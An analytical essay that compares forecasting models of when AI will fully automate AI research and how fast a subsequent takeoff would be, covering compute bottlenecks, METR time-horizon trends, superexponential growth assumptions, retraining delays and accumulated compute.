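In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns to software research, centred on 1.2. They simulated progress after AI has fully automated AI research, with the number of chips held constant. They attributed half of recent AI progress to software and assumed that AI research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. They also adjusted the returns upwards because better software makes AI researchers more capable, as well as reducing the compute needed to run them.

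A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that the formal presentation hides how little evidence there is. Half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The complaint is fair about the precision of the results, but the wide range for returns mostly reflects a shortage of data that affects everyone else's estimates too.

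The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the problem by estimating research taste directly. Its *m* depends on how quickly AI moves through the human range of research taste as effective compute grows, and on how much more value the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does. In December 2025, the project estimated the first of these from data on how fast AI had passed through the human range at other skills.

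According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his median for the climb from 2.1 to 2.3 and his median for the best researchers' advantage from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. If β stays at 0.315, these changes raise *m* by about 16% and lower *b* from 1.2 to 1.07. Kokotajlo's estimates, 3 for the climb and about 4-fold for the advantage, would give a *b* of about 0.9. Lifland and Kokotajlo work on the same model and have similar views of how good top researchers are, but their estimates imply different answers on whether research taste alone would make progress accelerate.

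In preliminary results from the same evaluation, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks may be easier for AI than choosing a research programme whose value becomes clear only after months of experiments. The evidence for a faster climb therefore favours Kokotajlo's view but is still limited.

### Whether experiments hold research back

All these estimates leave open what extra labour can achieve without extra chips for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

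Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. A common formula for the amount of experimental work, *X*, is

*X* = (½ *C*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*C* is compute and *L* is labour, both measured relative to their starting levels, and the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). The equal weights are only for illustration. When ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and *X* becomes the square root of *C* × *L*, a case known as Cobb–Douglas. Adding labour then increases *X* without limit, but with diminishing returns. When ρ is negative, the amount of compute limits how large *X* can get, however much labour is added. The table shows how much *X* grows if labour increases and compute does not.

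| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.87 (ρ = −0.155) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 88 |
| 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottleneck makes almost no difference while AI merely doubles research labour. At a hundred times the labour, it makes a fivefold difference.

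The AI Futures Model has a median ρ of about −0.155, but its builders are very unsure of this value. Their 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201, which covers nearly the whole right-hand column. Kwa uses Cobb–Douglas instead. Lifland avoided it because it implies that unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed research staff. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, and he pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 during the period he models. The top two rows are indeed close over that range.

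The econometric evidence is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour replaces compute. In its basic estimate, the two are substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could largely make up for scarce chips. In a second estimate, which takes into account that experiments may have to be near the scale of the best current models, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of chips holds research back. The data provide little basis for choosing between these estimates because they cover only four companies, and staff and compute both grew quickly at each.

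Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small models are enough to test an idea, better software reduces the compute each test needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more tests. If a test needs a model close to the frontier, the compute required rises as the frontier advances. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that if software progress doesn't greatly reduce the compute needed for experiments, a model of research with labour as its only input overstates the case for runaway progress.

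Some historical evidence supports the importance of scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses a mistake in how developers divided compute between larger models and more training data, which they corrected only in 2022. The correction may have taken so long because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge. Even clever work on small models would not have revealed such a problem quickly. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, rules out runaway progress from software alone by assumption.

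Those who expect a weaker bottleneck reply that past research is a poor guide to what AI researchers would do. Companies have had plenty of chips relative to skilled staff, so they have had little reason to save compute. With abundant labour, they could shift to research that needs fewer experiments, and Lifland expects this to make takeoff faster than the AI Futures Model shows. AI researchers might also stop failing experiments sooner or learn more from each result. Kwa doubts that the usual formula still holds with such extreme amounts of labour, since the forecasters estimated its parameters by imagining human staff with more or less compute.

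Research taste is another possible way around the ceiling. The AI Futures Model multiplies experimental work by research taste, so better choices of experiment keep adding to progress after extra coding labour has stopped helping. This makes a taste-only singularity possible even with fixed compute. But a commenter on the model's announcement says researchers acquire taste by running experiments and lose it as the field moves on. If so, a shortage of experiments would limit taste too, and *m* would be smaller than measurements on established research problems suggest.

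The doubled pace of AI R&D reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is also evidence against a very tight bottleneck. If AI labour alone explained the doubling, a labour exponent of 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, would require 32 times as much labour per remaining task.

### What a severe bottleneck does to each forecast

A shortage of experiment compute delays arrival somewhat. When the AI Futures Project added experiment compute to a model that had counted only labour, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved about a year later. The shortage can affect takeoff much more, because labour grows far faster than the supply of chips during that period.

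In the growth equation, the bottleneck lowers *m*. With Cobb–Douglas inputs and a constant number of chips, *m* equals the labour exponent if labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Kwa's ranges are about 0.1 to 0.35 for that exponent and 0.3 to 1 for β, so software could sustain its own acceleration only in a small part of his parameter space. With ρ below zero, *m* also falls as labour accumulates. For ρ = −0.155 and equal weights, it starts at 0.5 and drops below 0.4 once labour has grown 14-fold. A takeoff with a β of 0.4 would therefore accelerate at first and then slow down long before research reached the 88-fold ceiling.

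After that, progress depends mainly on new chips. If chip production grows more slowly in later years, later takeoffs will be slower, especially if research cannot proceed without chips. This strengthens the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. But the earlier research is automated, the greater the shortage of chips. In Kwa's simulations, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today if AI research is almost fully automated by 2030, and about as much as today if that happens in 2035. The shortage weakens the link because it most slows the earliest takeoffs, which would otherwise be among the fastest.

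## Faster-than-exponential capability growth

To turn growth in effective compute into an arrival date, a forecaster has to know how much ability each order of magnitude (OOM) adds. The AI Futures Model originally measured coding ability by METR's time horizon, and its builders expected each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the one before. Such growth makes every milestone arrive earlier and shortens the gaps between the later ones, so it could strongly link early arrival to fast takeoff.

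### How METR measures the time horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then tries each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to human time. With time in minutes and *p* as the chance of success, the curve has the form

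ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(human time)

The number *a* reflects how well the AI does on one-minute tasks, and *b* reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right side equals zero, which is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 1, the horizon is 32 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of a freelancer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

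In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its comparison, an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T*, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

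*T* · (1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is less than 1, *qⁿ* shrinks towards zero, and the total time never exceeds *T*/(1 − *q*). The horizon becomes infinite at that time. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| *q* | Ten doublings | Last three of the ten | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 60 months | 18 months | never |
| 0.95 | 48 months | 12 months | after 120 months |
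| 0.9 | 39 months | 8 months | after 60 months |
| 0.8 | 27 months | 3 months | after 30 months |

If the horizon starts at one hour, ten doublings raise it to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. The last three doublings take it from about three working weeks to half a year. Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 cuts the total time for all ten doublings by a little over half, but cuts the time for the last three by five-sixths. A forecaster who is unsure about *q* will therefore expect early arrival to go with fast takeoff, as long as the horizon defines both the start and end of takeoff.

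A low *q* also makes the choice of milestone less important. Lifland has used a required horizon of about 125 years for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo thinks is far too high. Starting from a one-hour horizon, it takes 11 doublings to reach one working year and 18 to reach 125 working years. If every doubling takes six months, the longer requirement delays the milestone by 42 months, but if the first takes six months and *q* is 0.9, the delay is only 10 months.

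### Why the horizon might become infinite

Lifland gives the main argument in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He expects AI to eventually outperform the best humans at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, because there would be no task length beyond which it fails. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This could happen in a sudden jump, but Lifland finds a gradual change more plausible. Kokotajlo adds that even someone who expects a jump should be unsure of its date, and averaging over the possible dates gives a smooth curve.

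Another argument is that as tasks get longer, extending them further may take fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge. But someone who can manage a 100-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and abandon a failing approach, and needs little more to manage a 500-year one. These general skills also help at every step of a long task, so a small improvement in them can help many times over.

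METR's curve shows how steady progress could produce an infinite horizon. If *a* stays at 5 while *b* falls from 1 to 0.5, the horizon rises from 32 minutes to 17 hours, even though the AI is no better at one-minute tasks. As *b* approaches zero, success depends less and less on task length, and the horizon grows without limit. Lifland predicts that the curve will flatten in this way, but he thought it might not have started to.

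A flatter curve would also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. In a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a reader noticed the two diverging after years of moving together. We would expect this if Lifland's argument is right, though another participant attributed the divergence to noise in the 50% estimates.

### Objections to the assumption

METR's time horizon depends on how often an AI succeeds, not on whether it outperforms people, who also fail more often at longer tasks. If an AI remains better than humans but its success rate falls as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite. AI 2027's forecasters acknowledged this. METR also bases a task's length on the average time of only the people who complete it, so a task that only one person in 10,000 can do, and does in an hour, would count as a one-hour task. An AI that succeeded at 30% of such tasks would have a horizon of less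 than an hour, despite outperforming almost everyone.

Lifland prefers a definition of time horizon that assumes a suitable person will always finish the task eventually and requires the AI to be at least as efficient as that person. An AI that beats humans at everything then has an infinite horizon almost by definition. METR's data measure something else, so this argument for faster-than-exponential growth applies most clearly to a quantity that nobody has tracked yet.

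The argument also doesn't establish when the bend occurs. A computational physicist who went through the code of the AI 2027 timeline model centred a long critique on this. In the model's superexponential case, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, before counting any help from AI in research. That limit, *T*/(1 − *q*), doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. When someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

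The critic then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The original model also included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

The critic did not accept that long tasks are increasingly alike, either. An amateur with tutorials might finish a week-long programming job, but a year-long one usually needs someone with years of experience. AI also has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

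Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They still found their curve more plausible than the critic's alternative. They said the case for doublings getting easier is much stronger at long horizons, which is why some of their simulations began with exponential growth and switched to superexponential growth later. They still gave superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without any superexponential growth built in.

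After the exchange, Lifland raised his probability of superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%, with a wide range for *q*. To choose the range, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without checking what that implied for *q*, and then looked for the values that matched best. He also gave some weight to fitting past data. This procedure guards against choosing *q* for the date it produces, but the range still depends on one person's intuition about projects that last centuries.

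A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that even if horizons will shoot upwards, AI may need just as much effective compute to replace programmers. The mapping from effective compute to METR's time horizons might be all that changes. Suppose a forecaster expects the Automated Coder at 4 OOMs beyond today's AI because an exponential trend reaches a one-year horizon there. If the trend turns out to reach one year at 2 OOMs, either the Automated Coder is nearer or a one-year horizon indicates less ability than the forecaster thought. One of the model's builders replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI can do the job. That is reasonable, but the strength of the evidence depends on how closely METR's tasks resemble the job.

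Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the horizon would be more like hours or days. The AI Futures Project bases its Automated Coder requirement on the 80% horizon, which would lie somewhere between those figures. A horizon of decades at 50% reliability would therefore not show that AI could replace a company's programmers, even on this kind of work.

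### Where the measurements stand

In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its older set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November, after METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

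Time horizons are clearly growing faster than they did before 2024, but their growth does not seem to be accelerating now. METR had already found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and early 2025. Between that report and the November update, horizons doubled five or six times. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would now be about two months. So a *q* of 0.9, at least measured in calendar time, fits poorly with the record for tasks of up to a week.

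Kokotajlo had suggested that the pace changed in 2024 because companies began to scale up reinforcement learning. Other benchmarks also rose faster, although nobody expects those to become infinite. He thought the pace would probably drop again once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute, but the November figures show no drop.

Part of the earlier speed-up may also come from the tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fits a flexible curve relating the time tasks take humans to their difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model improving at a steady rate would therefore seem to accelerate as it crossed that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of human time, as an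 exponential trend requires.

None of this rules out a bend at longer horizons, where Lifland's argument is strongest. A bend would be hard to recognise quickly, because the first few doublings look much the same with or without it. Going from GPT-5's horizon to a 40-hour week takes about four doublings. These take 16.5 months at a constant four months each, or 14 months if the first takes four months and *q* is 0.9. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which is more than one doubling.

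The doubling time was much steadier, moving by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. However, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias remains untested. Errors that mainly affect the newest models are a particular problem for estimating *q*, because they bend the curve instead of shifting all of it. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected such an error. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

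The new open-ended tasks show a different limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI might still lack the judgement needed to run a research programme even if its time horizon on checkable tasks became infinite tomorrow.

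### Counting the same acceleration twice

Horizon growth can accelerate for two reasons, which look identical on a graph of horizon against date. Each doubling may take less effective compute, or effective compute may grow faster because AI is helping with research. Lifland's *q* describes only the first. In the AI Futures Model, each doubling takes *q* times as many OOMs of effective compute as the last, and other equations determine how many years those OOMs take. The two effects can also offset each other or be hidden by outside events. If investment in chips slows, for example, horizons could grow at a constant rate over time even though each doubling takes less effective compute.

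Suppose every doubling requires the same effective compute, but AI's help makes research 11% faster with each one, so each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last. A forecaster who looks only at dates will conclude that *q* is 0.9. If the forecaster applies this figure to effective compute and then adds the research speed-up, each doubling will take 0.81 times as long as the last. If arrival takes ten doublings and the first lasts six months, this double-counting brings arrival forward from 39 months to 28 and shortens the last three doublings from 7.8 months to 3.4.

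In principle, the AI 2027 model kept the research speed-up separate from superexponential growth. It applied the speed-up to every simulation, so even its "exponential" cases curved upwards over time. But the critic found that those cases also included some superexponential growth. The method based on RE-Bench started its extrapolation from a later date and assumed a doubling time of about three months, a third shorter than the estimate for the present, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened the doubling time by then. The model used the shorter figure in the exponential cases too.

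The AI Futures Model had a subtler version of the problem until August 2026. It estimated how much effective compute each horizon doubling takes by matching past horizons to a simulated history in which people did all the research. If AI had already been helping, effective compute had grown faster than in that history, so the model underestimated how much later doublings would take. It then added AI's help when it simulated future years. Both steps made the forecast arrival too early. The error was small while AI contributed little, but it would have grown as AI did more of the research.

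The risk of misreading a steeper horizon trend is greater now. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right, a steeper trend over the next year would be weak evidence that doublings are getting easier.

### How much the arrival date depends on it

Kwa's range for the Automated Coder, 2028 to 2049, is wide partly because the limit *T*/(1 − *q*) depends on how far *q* is from 1. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the time until the horizon becomes infinite. At 0.99, growth is still superexponential, but the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 in one of the builders' test runs. The expected slowdown in chips and hiring also widens the range, because each extra order of magnitude takes longer in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

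In December 2025, Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential trend with his other settings unchanged, and his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the forecast was 2030. So four of the five years of delay depended on which stretch of past data he extrapolated. In the older AI 2027 model, the choice between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth shifted the forecast by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028.

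Kokotajlo doubted that the other settings should stay the same in such a test. On the natural reading of "horizon", an AI has a one-year horizon if a company should use it for tasks much shorter than a year and hire people for much longer ones. An AI that replaces all programmers has no finite horizon in this sense. Someone who believes in an exponential trend must therefore mean something else by "horizon", and may need a different requirement for the Automated Coder. Changing only *q* may exaggerate how much two thoughtful forecasters would disagree.

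The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. These changes, together with new data, brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

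A model can forecast early automation without assuming that time horizons grow superexponentially. Kwa's model for METR doesn't use time horizons at all, and its median forecast for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032.

### How far the assumption reaches into takeoff

The AI Futures Model uses the horizon only to find the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. Horizons continue to grow after that point, but progress towards superintelligence in the model depends on research taste, how efficiently AI codes, and the supply of chips. A low *q* therefore does not shorten the takeoff in the same way as it shortens the last three doublings in the table. It would if the model treated superintelligence as simply a longer horizon than the Automated Coder's.

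*q* does not affect takeoff through research taste, even though taste also rises with effective compute. The model fixes the level of taste AI has when the Automated Coder arrives, however much effective compute that takes, and taste then rises at a separately chosen rate. If a lower *q* halves the distance to the Automated Coder, AI has the same taste when it gets there, and its taste improves just as much with each further OOM of effective compute. Whether progress then accelerates depends on *m* and β from the growth equation, which does not include *q*.

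The rest is mostly the effect of the starting date, which explains the longer takeoffs in the test runs with harder doublings. One of the builders also delayed the Automated Coder to August 2040, mainly by raising the horizon it needs. Takeoff then lasted four years and three months, almost the same as in the runs that changed *q* or the present doubling time.

The assumption therefore contributes less to the coupling than its mathematics suggests. Someone who thinks doublings get easier because general skills carry over to longer tasks might also expect AI to acquire research taste quickly. The AI Futures Model represents that belief through a correlation its builders impose between coding and taste, not through the horizon curve.

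### Why coding uplift relies less on the assumption

The value of *q* matters most when many doublings remain. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 125 years takes 18 doublings. If the first takes six months, all 18 take 108 months under exponential growth but 51 months if *q* is 0.9. Coding uplift needs far fewer doublings. Kokotajlo's 21 months cover just over four, and a *q* of 0.9 would shorten them only to 18 months.

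*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* prefers uplift as an anchor partly for this reason. The uplift target is also easier to imagine, since people can at least discuss whether AI that replaces all programmers would make coding 20 or 30 times as fast.

The model still includes the belief that AI will eventually do everything, but now through the ceiling on the share of coding tasks that AI can do. This share follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, by default 105%. AI therefore reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute, and uplift grows faster than exponentially as AI nears that level. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, as in Kwa's model, there would always be some work left for people. Kwa called the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but it mainly affects growth close to full automation, whereas *q* affects every doubling from the present onwards.

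The drawback of using uplift is weaker data. METR can time people on a fixed set of tasks, but to measure uplift it needs programmers who will work without AI, and hardly any are now willing to. Lifland had hoped to rely on uplift studies. Without them, forecasters depend more on staff surveys.

By November, the debate over the curve mattered less to the forecasts. By then, Lifland and colleagues were all predicting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research, not because the horizon trend had started to bend.

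## Parameters that move one forecast alone or push the two apart

In the AI Futures Model, the time horizon changes when takeoff begins but has almost no other effect on it. Several other inputs also widen the spread of only one forecast, which weakens the correlation that the shared parameters create. There are also a few reasons to expect takeoff to be fast if AI arrives late.

### Inputs on either side of the Automated Coder

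Before Kwa built his own model, he commented below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* with two lists of the inputs that most affected the AI Futures Model's forecasts, and no input appears in both. The date of the Automated Coder depended most on how superexponential the growth of time horizons is, the current doubling time and the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depended most on the research taste slope, which is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

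The required horizon is the simplest example of a parameter that moves one forecast alone. When Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one, he moved his forecast for the Automated Coder earlier but did not change his view of what AI would have to do afterwards.

The research taste slope is how much AI's research taste improves in a year of progress at the 2025 pace, measured in standard deviations of human ability. A researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median is better than 99.9% of researchers and, by Lifland's current estimate, gets four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Lifland sets the slope at 2.3, which makes AI's experiments 2.8 times as valuable after a year of such progress. Kokotajlo sets it at 3, which makes them 3.8 times as valuable.

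A steeper slope should also delay the Automated Coder slightly. The model fixes AI's taste at that milestone, so the faster taste improves, the worse it must have been before. One year of progress before the milestone, AI is 3 standard deviations short of that level with Kokotajlo's slope and 2.3 with Lifland's. With a steeper slope, AI therefore helps less with choosing experiments before the milestone. The delay is probably small, because AI at first replaces only the judgement of a company's weakest researchers. Taken alone, a steeper slope leads to a later arrival and a faster takeoff, but in the simulations, the link that the model's builders impose between coding and taste works against this effect.

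Kwa listed six more inputs that could stretch the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. One is the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, which seems like it should affect both forecasts. It may not be on the Automated Coder list because the model derives that milestone's compute requirement from a trend, so a higher growth rate also raises the requirement and the date hardly changes.

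Another of the six is how far AI must improve after the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to reach TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually everything. This affects only the last part of takeoff. Tadepalli notes that people who expect advanced AI late often think this step must wait for data from fields outside AI research. If they are right, a system could make every AI researcher obsolete in 2027 and still take years to learn other professions.

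In *AI Takeoff* (2026), LessWrong user ronbodkin modifies the AI Futures Model to show how large such an effect could be. The modified model splits research taste into two skills. One is predicting which results from small experiments will hold up at scale, where AI gets quick feedback. The other is judging whether a measured improvement is valuable in practice, which is much harder to check. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress, but in February 2029 if the second improves by only 0.5. The 0.5 is an assumption, and a forecaster could change it by a factor of six without contradicting anything known about AI's progress in coding.

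### Time to retrain

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model applied every software improvement to the leading company's AI immediately, ignoring the months it takes to train a new system. When the AI Futures Project began to simulate the company's training runs, takeoff became somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameter values, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple example to explain why retraining would only slightly slow the acceleration of AI progress. Suppose AI has fully automated AI research, and software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training time must also halve. The company can halve it by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally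 capable system in half the time, instead of a better system in the same time. The pace of the cycle then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so progress still accelerates.

If one software doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace of research, a company that has to retrain its models would need two. Retraining therefore makes a much larger proportional difference to the most explosive takeoffs than to slower ones.

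Forethought's numerical model gives larger delays. It starts with AI that took 100 days to train and software that doubles in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. The table shows the time until software efficiency becomes infinite in the equations or, in practice, until it reaches some limit the model leaves out.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
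|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With 100-day runs, retraining makes every takeoff in the table roughly three times as long. This model therefore gives little support to the idea that retraining lengthens the fastest takeoffs proportionally more. It does show why takeoffs under a year become rare, since tripling a five-month takeoff makes it longer than a year.

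The two calculations differ because the simpler one assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The numerical model assumes research is already ten times as fast while a training run still takes 100 days, which makes sense only if automation comes suddenly. A narrow automation gap could therefore shorten the transition to full automation but leave companies with long training runs just afterwards. So far, training runs for frontier language models have been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A company could reverse that trend if speed became more valuable than size, and some improvements, such as better tools and cheaper ways to run a model, need no retraining.

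Retraining has little effect on the arrival date as long as each generation of AI takes much longer to develop than to train. It mainly slows the fastest takeoffs, which in the AI Futures Model tend to follow early arrival. Including retraining should therefore weaken the link between early arrival and fast takeoff.

### Accumulated compute

Kokotajlo's reason for doubting the correlation in his own model goes further, because it would reverse the link. Part of him thinks that if AI arrives late, takeoff should be "extremely fast". His argument has three premises:

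1. The longer the wait, the more compute the world will have when AI crosses the relevant threshold.
2. The first methods to cross it will use compute wastefully.
3. Developers will be able to make AI far more capable soon afterwards, by using the extra compute and removing the waste.

The first premise is nearly certain, barring a collapse in chip production. Whether the third follows depends on why the wait was long.

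Suppose capability rises smoothly with effective compute, and AI arrives late because the threshold is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher than expected. The world has more chips by then, but developers needed the larger training run to reach the threshold. They do not have another 2 OOMs in reserve, so they must wait for more chips or better software to go further, as they would have after an early arrival.

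Even then, the developer keeps some advantage, because chips that have trained a system can later run copies of it. If the extra 2 OOMs come entirely from chips, the developer has 100 times the compute. An AI model trained with 100 times the compute is about ten times as large and needs about ten times as much compute to run, so the developer can run about ten times as many copies. In Kwa's equation, with a labour exponent of 0.2, ten times the labour makes software research about 1.6 times as fast. That would speed up takeoff noticeably, but not nearly enough to make it extremely fast.

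AI could also arrive late because software improved slowly. A threshold of 10^30 effective FLOP can be crossed with a run of 10^27 FLOP and software 1,000 times as efficient as in 2020, or with a run of 10^29 FLOP and software ten times as efficient as in 2020. The second developer has 100 times the compute, but if its less efficient software also makes each copy need 100 times the compute to run, both developers can run the same number of copies. The second developer has more room to improve its software, however. If β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, the same research effort improves the less efficient software ten times as fast.

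That calculation assumes that β is the same in both cases and that researchers are equally productive. If software lagged because few people worked on it, AI researchers could quickly find the neglected ideas. If it lagged despite years of heavy effort, good ideas are probably scarce, so AI researchers will struggle to find them too and wasteful methods won't lead to a fast takeoff.

There is some evidence that the first AI with a given ability is often expensive to run. In the comments on the AI Futures Model, one of its builders wrote that once AI can do something at great expense, the cost usually falls very quickly. But this happens whether the ability arrives early or late. It would reverse the correlation between the two forecasts only if later methods were more wasteful than earlier ones, perhaps because developers with more chips can use cruder approaches. The definition of the Automated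 Coder also excludes the most wasteful systems, because the AI has to replace the company's programmers while running on 5% of the company's compute.

The argument is much stronger if arrival depends on something that more compute can't provide. Kokotajlo names two limitations of current AI that he finds especially plausible, though he doubts that either has to be overcome before AI research speeds up dramatically. AI systems don't learn continuously from their work as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. Suppose AI can't match human experts until somebody has a new idea about one of these limitations, and that a training run of 10^28 FLOP is enough once the idea exists. Suppose also that superintelligence takes 4 OOMs more compute.

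If someone has the idea when the largest feasible run is 10^29 FLOP, developers have 1 OOM to spare. They must gain the other 3 through new chips and better software, which would take about three years at 1 OOM a year. If the idea comes 15 years later, when a run of 10^33 FLOP is feasible, they have 5 OOMs to spare and could train a superintelligence without more chips or better software. Takeoff would then last as long as it took to try the idea at larger scales, perhaps a few training runs.

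This could fail in two main ways. First, finding the missing idea may itself depend on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress consists of algorithms that help only at new, larger scales. Researchers would then find the idea soon after they had enough compute for runs large enough to reveal it, and would have little compute to spare. Second, investors may not keep buying chips for 15 years if AI stays well short of replacing experts, because the revenue that was supposed to pay for the chips would be delayed too. The AI Futures Model takes compute growth as given, so its chips keep accumulating however disappointing AI turns out to be.

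The model also doesn't represent the kind of delay that Kokotajlo's argument depends on. In the model, AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone at a certain level of effective compute, so if a user delays the milestone by raising that level, all the additional compute goes into reaching it. The correlation in the model's output is therefore little evidence against his doubt.

### Slower growth in chips and staff

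In the model, takeoff is slower if it starts later, because the model's builders expect compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years. They suggest several reasons, including limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. When they adopted lower growth projections in December 2025, the forecast date of the superhuman coder slipped by about a year.

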